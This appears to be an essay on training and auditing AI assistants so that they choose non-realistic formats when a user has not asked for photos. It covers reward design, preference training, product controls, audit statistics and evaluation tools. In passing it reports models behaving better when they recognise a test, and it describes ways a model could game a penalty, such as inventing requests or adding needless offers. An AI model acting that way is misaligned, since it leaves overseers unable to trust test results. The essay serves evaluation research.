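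The variants had to be close to the originals. A model can easily detect that a customer service tool won't give tomorrow's weather, but it may miss that a database of student records doesn't contain grades. Prompts about format should be equally close and differ only in whether the user requested or needs realism.

| Prompt | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| "What would our high street look like under two metres of water?" | Map with the depth marked | Lifelike picture |
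| The same, plus "Make it look like a photo" | Lifelike picture | Drawing |
| The same, plus "It has to match the footage in our film" | Lifelike picture | Map |
| The same, plus "My insurer would want photos if it happened" | Map with the depth marked | Lifelike picture |

The insurance prompt mentions photos without asking for one, so a model that had only learned to react to the word would get it wrong.

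The developer should also check the examples it already has. In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Metis to use code and search more selectively. Many of the existing demonstrations came from weaker models that had needed tools for simple questions, so the researchers removed every question their own starting model could answer without tools in all eight attempts. A developer could likewise remove examples that add a lifelike picture to an already adequate answer.

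Some existing data may teach the wrong habit. *InterMT* (2025), a project on conversations that mix text with other media, includes a prompt that lists the formats a model may use. If the list contains anything besides text, the model must include "at least one" non-text format when relevant. An assistant trained on the resulting conversations could easily learn to add a picture simply because that format is available.

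### Imitation and preference training

Imitation training uses prompts paired with good replies and makes the model more likely to produce similar replies. Preference training uses a good and a bad reply to the same prompt and makes the good one more likely relative to the bad one. Ross and colleagues compared the two methods on small models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

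| Model and training | Chose the right kind of reply | Made the correct call when a tool was needed | Avoided irrelevant tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ordinary tool training | 49.1% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B, with imitation | 68.2% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8B, with preferences | 70.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| 4B, ordinary tool training | 47.8% | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B, with imitation | 67.8% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
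| 4B, with preferences | 69.1% | 54.0% | 77.4% |

Training by imitation helped both models avoid unnecessary tool calls but made them worse at calling tools they needed. Preference training avoided that loss in the larger model and reduced it in the smaller one. The data may be part of the reason, since in half of the preference pairs the preferred reply was a correct tool call and the rejected reply was a faulty one. For pictures, the equivalent would be many pairs in which the user asked for a photograph and the rejected reply got a detail wrong.

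Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, used preference training to reduce unnecessary tool calls on maths problems. They paired replies to the same problem, preferring those with no call or one call to those with many. Calls fell by 82.8% in one 32-billion-parameter model, from about three per problem to about half a call, and its accuracy improved by about 3%. In a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, calls fell by only 22.7%.

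These researchers could test whether a tool call was necessary by taking the tool away and checking the answer. No such test exists for whether someone needed a lifelike picture, so a person or a grading model has to judge. I expect the labels to be noisier and the results somewhat worse.

### Training with a written specification

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the text of a rule as well as examples of it. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but without any safety data. It puts the relevant policy in the system prompt, has the model reason about the policy and answer, and keeps the good results. It then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model to imitate the reasoning and answers, so the model learns to recall the policy without seeing it. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning, in which a grader that can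 see the policy scores the model's replies.

According to OpenAI, developers who used older constitution-based training used the written principles only to label which replies were better, and the model was never shown the text. OpenAI reports that its o1 model became better at refusing malicious requests while refusing fewer harmless ones. Both improvements would be valuable here, since the aim is to stop the assistant from generating unrequested photographs while still letting it generate requested ones.

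*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer resources. One copy of a model acts as both teacher and student. The student replies without seeing the constitution, and the teacher, which has the constitution in its system prompt, scores how likely it would have been to write the same reply. Training moves the student towards the teacher by adjusting only a small add-on to the original model. This can help with choosing formats only if the model already chooses well with the rule in its prompt, because the student can't learn restraint that the teacher doesn't show.

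OpenAI extended deliberative alignment in 2025 with "safe-completions", which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The model learns to choose between answering fully, giving a limited answer within the safety policy, and refusing with an explanation and alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each reply gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

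r = h · s.

The reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, so a dangerous reply earns nothing however helpful it is, and a useless one earns little however safe. The method suits offering a map instead of a photograph, because a constructive alternative can count as helpful. Suppose the map in the flood example scores 0.61 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. It beats a generated photo with a helpfulness score of 0.75 only if the photo's safety score is below about 0.81. It beats a video with a helpfulness score of 0.92 only if the video's safety score is below about 0.66, so the grader has to be stricter with more impressive media.

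Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completions with refusal training in two models that were otherwise alike. Human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. The comparison between two released models, GPT-5 and the older o3, gave similar results, although those models differed in many other ways.

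*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that takes this approach, training models to offer explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. But Yuan and colleagues tested text answers to sensitive requests, such as questions about crime. A request for a picture of a flood is much less alarming, and a grader could easily give the lifelike version a safety score of 1 unless the written policy requires a lower one.

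### How large should the penalty be?

A simpler reward starts with the quality of the answer, Q, and subtracts a penalty p for unrequested realism:

R = Q − p · U,

where U is 1 if the reply contains realistic media that the user didn't request, and 0 otherwise.

Zeng and colleagues use a similar formula for tools. In their analysis, a model that maximises its reward calls a tool only when the improvement in its chance of being right is worth more than the penalty for the call. If there is no penalty, an improvement of 0.0001 is enough. When they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model only for correct answers, its calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. An assistant rewarded only for satisfying raters would presumably learn to add pictures in the same way.

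In the flood example, the map has a quality of 61 and the generated photo 75, so the photo earns the higher reward until the penalty reaches 14. But the grader will sometimes misjudge whether there was a request. If q is the probability that it sees none, the expected penalty is q · p, and the model should stop generating when

p > (Q of the realistic reply − Q of the plain reply) / q.

All the numbers in this table are invented.

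| Request | Gain in quality from realism | Chance the grader sees no request | Penalty at which the model stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last night's flood, answered with a photo | 14 | 95% | 15 |
| Last night's flood, answered with a video | 31 | 95% | 33 |
| A photo of a room and "which sofa colours would work here?" | 30 | 60% | 50 |
| "Show me this kitchen with green tiles", with a photo | 40 | 20% | 200 |
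| "Generate a photorealistic image of a gift basket" | 60 | 2% | 3,000 |

With a penalty of 40, the model stops generating the flood photo and the video but still generates the other three. At 60 it also stops showing the sofa, and at 250 it stops showing the kitchen, even though the user asked to see it. It still generates the gift basket because the grader almost never misreads such a plain request.

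If the developer instead penalized every realistic image, requested or not, q would be 1 in every row. Any penalty above 60 would stop the gift basket, and no penalty could stop the video without also stopping the sofa picture. So the quality of the request detector matters at least as much as the size of the penalty. Limiting the number of calls, which *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) describes as a common way to control tool use, doesn't help much either, because a limit of one picture per reply still allows one unwanted picture.

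Training is less exact than this calculation because a model learns general tendencies instead of calculating separately for each prompt. Yan and colleagues gave accuracy a weight of 1 and tried different weights for using tools sparingly. On a test of fine visual detail, the model scored 88.7% with no weight on sparing tool use, 88.0% with a weight of 0.10, 91.1% with 0.15 and 87.4% with 0.20. The 0.15 weight was best or tied for best on all five tests, and the researchers think 0.20 discouraged tool calls the model needed.

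A penalty that is too small can also fail. Yan and colleagues used a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several replies to a prompt and learns from how each compares with the group's average. If the replies vary greatly in accuracy, a small penalty hardly affects the comparison. They conclude that combining accuracy and economy in one reward can't fix overuse.

That conclusion seems too strong, because Zeng and colleagues combined them successfully. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, and they subtracted 0.05 from correct answers for each tool call, up to 16 calls. A correct answer therefore always earned at least 0.2, far more than a wrong one. Calls per problem fell from 5.1 to 1.7 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 2.8 to 1.1 in the 32-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in the smaller model and rose by 0.9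 in the larger.

Still, the method behind Metis is probably the better model for training the choice of format. It scores accuracy and economy separately, and compares economy only among correct replies. With it, tool use fell from 98% to 2% while accuracy improved. A developer could have the assistant write 16 replies to a prompt, ask a grader which are adequate, and favour the least risky of those. A map that didn't answer the question would get no credit for being safe. This approach is close to the threshold rule, whereas subtracting a fixed penalty from quality is a version of the trade-off rule.

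### What could go wrong

Raters may like vivid answers too much, and a grader trained on their choices would then overrate lifelike pictures. The developer could respond with a larger penalty, but that would also suppress useful pictures, such as the one of the sofa. It would be better to tell raters what the model invented in a picture before they score it.

A penalty that applies only to unrequested realism could also train the model to see requests for realism where there are none. A user who asks what something "looks like" may want a description, but the model could learn to treat the phrase as a request for a photograph. The grader should therefore judge the request from the user's words and ignore the model's interpretation of them. The graders for safe-completions work similarly, since they see only the prompt and the final response. For pictures, the grader must also check the image,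 because asking an image generator for "an illustration" can produce something that looks like a photograph.

The model could also learn to end every answer with "Want to see a photo?" and treat a yes as a request, so the grader should mark down needless offers.

Training might also overcorrect. *SMART* (2025), a study of tool overuse, also found large models such as GPT-4o failing to call tools they needed, possibly because they misjudged the task's difficulty. An assistant could similarly decide that a written description is good enough for someone choosing a sofa.

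The model might also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. OpenAI warns that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. After many examples about floods, it might learn to use maps for floods but still make lifelike pictures of fires. The developer can reduce this risk by varying the subject while keeping the matched prompts similar to each other.

It isn't known whether a rule learned on images would carry over to voices, but the closest evidence isn't encouraging. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) trained models on material about a charter with seven clauses, then fine-tuned them on examples that involved only five. The models followed those five as fully as the test could measure. On the other two, the earlier material raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another, so the models still broke those clauses about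 half the time or more. A developer that wants the rule to cover speech and video should include examples of both, such as one where the assistant sends the user's brother a reminder as a text message instead of a lifelike recording.

### Product controls

The simplest way for a company to change its product without retraining the model is to add an instruction to the system prompt. Leviathan and colleagues replaced a short passage on style in their system prompt with detailed instructions on colours and fonts, and the model generated images and icons to match. They didn't test realism, but "use illustrations unless the user asks for a photograph" might well work too. This default would have very little downside and still allow pictures.

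Instructions about whether to use a tool at all have worked less well. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, gave six models tasks of varying difficulty. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" made almost no difference. Telling them that tools were expensive reduced calls, including necessary ones. For each call per task that one small model cut, its accuracy fell by about 17 points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones, although Llama-3.3-70B lost almost no accuracy.

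Sun and colleagues had more success with a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state before it starts to reply. If the classifier predicts that the model can answer without a tool, the software starts the reply with a sentence saying so, and the model continues from there. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. A similar classifier might predict whether a user wants a photograph, but someone would first have to label thousands of prompts, and those judgements would again be noisy.

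*Model Guides You How to Draw* (2026) proposes a check slightly later in the process. It uses the early stages of image generation to estimate whether the finished picture would help, and can then stop generation before the picture is complete. The check is meant for models that draw pictures to aid their own reasoning, so it would need considerable adaptation to estimate what helps a user.

A confirmation step is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. When the model calls the image generator, the program pauses and asks the user whether to continue. To avoid asking about every picture, a company could give the model one tool for drawings and another for realistic images, and require confirmation only for the second. The drawing tool would need a fixed style and a check on the finished picture, since both tools might use the same generator.

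Withholding the realistic tool is the strongest control, but it also blocks people who need realism. It can also lead the model to call a tool it doesn't have. In Ross and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B chose a tool call 67% of the time when it had no tools at all. Preference training reduced this error from 19% to 1.2% in their own 8-billion-parameter model. Such a call can't produce a picture, but the reply might still promise one. For this situation, the *InterMT* prompt sensibly tells the model to answer in text and briefly explain why it hasn't used another format.

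Training reaches places that product controls don't. A default style in ChatGPT doesn't affect a shop's agent that another company built on the same model, whereas a trained tendency carries over to it. But product controls are much easier to inspect and reverse, and a company can introduce them within days. For chat, a non-realistic default style seems a reasonable place to start while the developer collects data for training. An agent that publishes on its owner's behalf needs a firmer control, so I'd withhold the tool for generating realistic media until the owner turns it on.

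## How could an outsider check that the rule is followed?

Suppose a company announces that its assistant now chooses the least risky adequate format. A regulator, a journalist or a consumer group could test this by sending the assistant many prompts and counting what comes back, much as the Brennan Center did with election fakes. They would need four measures:

1. the share of open-format prompts, which ask for neither a picture nor realism, that the assistant answers with realistic media
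2. the share of requests for "a picture", with no style named, that it renders as lifelike
3. the share of its plain answers that users find inadequate
4. the share of explicit, legitimate requests for realistic media that it wrongly downgrades, for example by sending a cartoon

The first two measures detect too much realism, and a company could score perfectly on both by switching off its image generator. The last two detect what would be lost by doing that. The figures in this table are invented.

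| Assistant | Open prompts answered with realistic media | "A picture" rendered lifelike | Plain answers users find inadequate | Explicit requests downgraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Vivid by default | 35% | 90% | 3% | 1% |
| Follows the rule | 1% | 10% | 5% | 2% |

Judged on the first two columns alone, the text-only assistant looks best, although it fails everyone who needs a picture.

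*Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) found a similar pattern in real models when it tested whether five of them returned the right formats for 893 prompts. Precision, the share of returned formats that the prompt called for, was between 99.4% and 100%, but recall, the share of needed formats that the models returned, was only 14.5% to 33.8%. The high precision is weak evidence of restraint, because most of the models couldn't generate images, audio or video through the interface the researchers used and so had little opportunity to add any. The two models with perfect precision, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, had the lowest recall.

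### Does the index penalise unneeded media?

It does so only in its secondary score, which combines precision P and recall R for each prompt:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

One of the prompts includes a document and the question "What's the average salary for my employees?", for which the right format is text. If a model answers in text and adds a picture, its recall is 1 but its precision is ½, so it scores 0.67 instead of 1. A model also scores 0.67 if it leaves out the picture when a prompt needs both text and a picture. Extra text doesn't lower the score.

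The index's main score doesn't count unneeded media, because it averages quality over only the formats the prompt called for. Patel and colleagues also told their human annotators not to judge media that nobody asked for, though the annotators could mention it in a comment.

The secondary score counts both photographs and drawings as images, so an assistant that replaced all its lifelike pictures with sketches would get the same precision. The main score can distinguish them only where a prompt's grading criteria specify a style, as they might when someone asks for a photo to be turned into a painting. The index can therefore help judge whether to generate a picture, but it is little help in judging how realistic the picture should look when the user hasn't named a style.

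In a second experiment, the researchers gave three models tools for generating images, audio and video. One model used the tools on 189 of the 893 prompts and another on 502, so models with the same tools can differ greatly in how readily they generate media. The researchers ran this experiment to test their grading method, but the prompts are public, so an outsider could repeat it to count unneeded pictures instead. The outsider could start with the 51 text-only prompts that need only text in reply.

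### Choosing the prompts

Realistic media can be a good answer to a prompt that leaves the format open, as with the question about sofa colours. The auditor should therefore decide before the test which prompts a plain format would answer well, and count realistic media as a failure only on those.

People will disagree about which format some prompts call for. Patel and colleagues told their writers to make the right format clear without naming it, and had at least two researchers review each prompt. They still changed the expected formats for about 30 prompts after hearing from the people who wrote the grading criteria. An auditor could have several people label each prompt independently and report the disputed ones as a separate group.

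Explicit requests should be for things the company's content policy clearly allows, such as a gift basket or a street for a film. Otherwise the auditor may count a justified refusal as a wrong downgrade. Keeping some prompts secret would also be sensible, because a company could train its model on the published ones.

### What the logs add

When a model calls OpenAI's image tool, an outsider with a developer account can see the rewritten prompt as well as the finished reply. The outsider has to let the model decide whether to call the tool, because a forced call doesn't show what the model would have chosen.

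Comparing the user's words, the rewritten prompt and the picture shows where the realism came from.

| User's words | Rewritten prompt | Picture | Source of the realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of our high street under water" | Asks for a photograph | Lifelike | The user |
| "A picture of our high street under water" | Adds "photograph, natural light" | Lifelike | The main model |
| The same | Names no style | Lifelike | The generator's default |
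| The same | Adds "watercolour" | Lifelike | The generator, despite its instructions |
| "How far up our high street would the water come?" | Asks for a photograph | Lifelike | The main model, which also chose to make a picture |

These cases need different remedies. A developer could fix the second and fifth by retraining the main model, and the third by having the main model always name a style.

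The rewritten prompt can also show where a request for a realistic image was wrongly downgraded. If the user asks for a photo and the rewritten prompt contains "cartoon", the main model made the change. If the rewritten prompt contains "photo" but the result is a cartoon, a later step made the change.

The method should work for at least one other developer, xAI, which also lets its model decide when to call the image tool and write the prompt for it.

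### Testing without logs

Someone using the ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini app can still apply all four measures, because each depends only on the user's words, the reply and what people think of it. But they can't see why a picture came out lifelike.

Outsiders can partly work out whether the main model or the image generator caused the realism by comparing the app's pictures with the generator's. OpenAI and xAI both let developers send a prompt straight to the generator. Suppose the generator alone makes a lifelike picture from "a flooded high street" 80% of the time, and the app does so 82% of the time with the same words. The generator's default probably explains most of the realism. If the generator's figure were 30%, the more likely cause would be the main model or an instruction the company had added to the app.

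Results from a developer account may not match what the public sees, which was OpenAI's objection to Full Fact's tests. An auditor could use the app to find out what people receive and the developer account to find out why. In the app, each test should begin in a new conversation with memory turned off, because an earlier request for photographs would give the assistant a good reason to send more.

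### How many prompts are enough?

If an assistant fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that n independent prompts produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

| Prompts with no failures | 95% upper limit | Failures per million prompts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 139,000 |
| 51 | 5.7% | 57,000 |
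| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A model could pass all 51 text-only prompts from the Modality Maturity Index and still add an unneeded picture to one reply in 20.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same calculation to public safety tests. If a model produced harmful output once in a thousand prompts, a test of 313 prompts would miss it 73% of the time. The largest test it covers had 2,100 prompts, still too few to rule out that rate with 95% confidence.

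An audit that finds a failure can still put a low upper limit on the failure rate. In a test of 3,000 prompts, that limit is 0.1% with no failures, about 0.16% with one and about 0.21% with two.

Repeating the same prompt is a poor way to reach 3,000. Suppose an auditor sends 200 prompts 20 times each and gets 4,000 replies. If the correlation between replies to the same prompt is 0.5, those replies are worth only

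4,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 381

independent ones. Treating them as 4,000 would make the margin of error look less than a third of its true size. This is a realistic worry, as *evalci* (2026) cites work in which the correct standard errors were more than three times the usual ones.

Repeating a prompt a few times helps show how the assistant usually handles it. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran safety prompts 20 times on a small Llama model. A single run agreed with the majority verdict 92.5% of the time, and three runs agreed 95% of the time. But new prompts are more useful than repeats for estimating a rate across all users.

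### Has the new version improved?

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes tests of 2,000 runs per model that typically find no failures before or after retraining. Such results put a low upper limit on both models' failure rates, but they can't show whether the retraining helped.

When failures are common enough to count, an auditor who gives each version a different set of prompts needs about

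n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts per version, where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 7.85 reflects the usual standards, a 5% risk of reporting a change that didn't happen and an 80% chance of detecting one that did.

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |

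Confirming that a rare failure has become half as common takes a very large number of prompts. An audit of a few hundred prompts can detect a large drop in how often an assistant generates realistic media when it shouldn't, but not a small drop in an assistant that already rarely does so.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question, which requires fewer prompts. If both versions get the same prompts, the number needed is about 7.85 × (c − d²) / d², where c is the share of prompts on which the versions differ and d is the change in the failure rate. For example, a new version might fix failures on 6% of prompts and introduce failures on 1%, lowering the failure rate from 10% to 5%. Then c is 0.07 and d is 0.05, so about 210 prompts are enough, instead of the 430 per version needed without pairing.

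The auditor has to keep the old version's results, or test both versions before the company withdraws the old one. The margins of error that many companies report may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small.

### Tests based on a behaviour specification

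OpenAI has published a test of how well its models follow its Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). The test has 596 prompts covering 225 specific points in the document. Each prompt comes with a short note on what compliance means in that case. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Model Spec, the conversation and the note, then grades the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

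GPT-4o passed 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important each prompt is or how often people ask similar things. They consider comparisons between models more informative.

The test covers only text. OpenAI says it measures behaviour involving images and agents internally, and plans to add both to the public test. Adding prompts about formats wouldn't be enough, because the grader also needs a rule to apply, and the Model Spec doesn't appear to have one.

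An outsider can already run the test, though grading takes a lot of computation. In a sample run of 587 prompts published by OpenAI, the model under test used about 259,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and the grader used 33 million, presumably because it processes the whole Model Spec again for each prompt. A grader with a one-page rule about formats would need far fewer tokens.

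In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from the outside. They had GPT-4.1 write test prompts for each statement in the companies' documents on how their models should behave, and kept 20 prompts per statement, or 2,360 in all. They then tested whether each company's models followed its document, using that company's own model as the judge. Average compliance was 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google.

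This method could test a rule about formats once a company published one. But with 20 prompts per statement, even finding no violations leaves an upper limit of 14% on the true violation rate, so the test would detect frequent violations but could miss rare ones.

### Automated auditors

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model to test another. An auditor model reads a short scenario, plays the user and simulates any tools, and a judge model scores the conversation. An outsider can write new scenarios and scoring criteria, according to the current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. For example, a shop owner in one scenario might ask for "a post about the spring sale", and the judge could score whether the tested model requests a realistic image of invented customers. Because the tools are simulated, this would test the model's decision and its image prompt,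 but not the picture.

Petri is better at finding problems than at counting them. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool for counting, which generates many scenarios about one chosen behaviour. The team tested it on models instructed to behave oddly in ten different ways, and it distinguished nine of them from the normal models. A format audit could be tested the same way, by telling an assistant to illustrate everything with photographs; if the assistant's score barely changes, the audit doesn't work.

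Models sometimes recognise a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that more realistic scenarios reduced signs that Claude models recognised a test by a median of 22%, and by 47% when combined with a filter that made the auditor model rewrite implausible messages. The problem is probably smaller for a question about floods, which looks like an ordinary question, than for an agent running an obviously fake shop.

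### Can an AI judge decide what is realistic or adequate?

An outsider can check whether a reply contains a picture without using a judge. Deciding whether the picture could pass for a photograph is harder, and the evidence on AI judges is mixed. In Patel and colleagues' study, a Gemini model and human annotators agreed on only 66.5% of images, but they were judging whether the image answered the request. Recognizing a photographic style may well be easier.

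As with watermark detectors, even a low false alarm rate matters when failures are rare. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of 3,000 drawings would raise 30 false alarms, so people should check every picture it flags and a random sample of the rest. If the judge catches only 80% of lifelike pictures and flags none of 3,000, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

An AI judge is less suited to deciding what is "adequate", because that depends on what the user needed. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges could follow a rule's wording and miss its purpose. For example, OpenAI's document told models to give only generic advice in an emergency, so the judges failed models that explained how to perform CPR. A judge might similarly fail a good diagram because the user asked what something "looks like".

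It would be better to give people a task, such as choosing a sofa. Half could choose from a list of colours and half from a lifelike picture. The auditor could then compare how satisfied they were when the sofa arrived or, more cheaply, how confident they were in their choice. If 400 participants judged plain answers and rated 10% of them inadequate, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

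An auditor who uses an AI judge should reword its instructions and check whether its verdicts change. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) includes a formula for how many items such a test needs. If a judge changes 5% of its verdicts when rerun with the same instructions, about 185 items are enough to detect a further five percentage points of change, and 477 are enough to detect three.

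### Free, paid, fast and slow

Products from the same company can behave differently. GPT-5 Instant passed 82% of OpenAI's Model Spec tests, while the slower GPT-5 Thinking passed 89%. The fast version of ChatGPT also did worse in the Brennan Center's first round of tests.

An auditor should test each version separately and weight the results by use. If a fast version fails on 2% of prompts, a slow one fails on 0.1%, and 90% of conversations use the fast one, the overall rate is 1.81%. A simple average would give 1.05%. Outside auditors rarely know how much each version is used, so they should also publish the separate figures.

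The software around a model also affects test results. Patel and colleagues tested models without a system prompt and say the scores don't describe the assistants people use. In 2026, Anthropic announced an add-on for Petri that runs tests with a product's real system prompt and software. It helps an outsider only if the product's company shares them.

### What companies could report themselves

Outsiders can't see some of the most useful evidence. Only the company knows how often people ask open questions, how many get a realistic image, and how many then ask for just a diagram.

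*Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, written by Chan for the research organisation GovAI, proposes that companies publish such evidence. It says they should report test results for every behaviour in their specifications, or explain why they have none. They should also publish results from after release, describe serious violations, and explain how they make models follow the specification. For choices of format, a company could report all four measures for each product, with the number of prompts behind each figure.

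Existing law probably wouldn't require this. Chan explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has companies submit their specifications to the AI Office, but any duty to document compliance is likely to cover only behaviour linked to systemic risks. Generating an unneeded picture of a flood is unlikely to be covered.

Chan also sees limits to his proposal. Outsiders may be unable to verify the figures, and a difference between 95% and 98% may mean little. Companies under pressure to score well might make their rules vaguer. Almost any reply would satisfy a rule like "Choose a suitable format", so an outside auditor should publish its own definition of a failure and apply it to every company.
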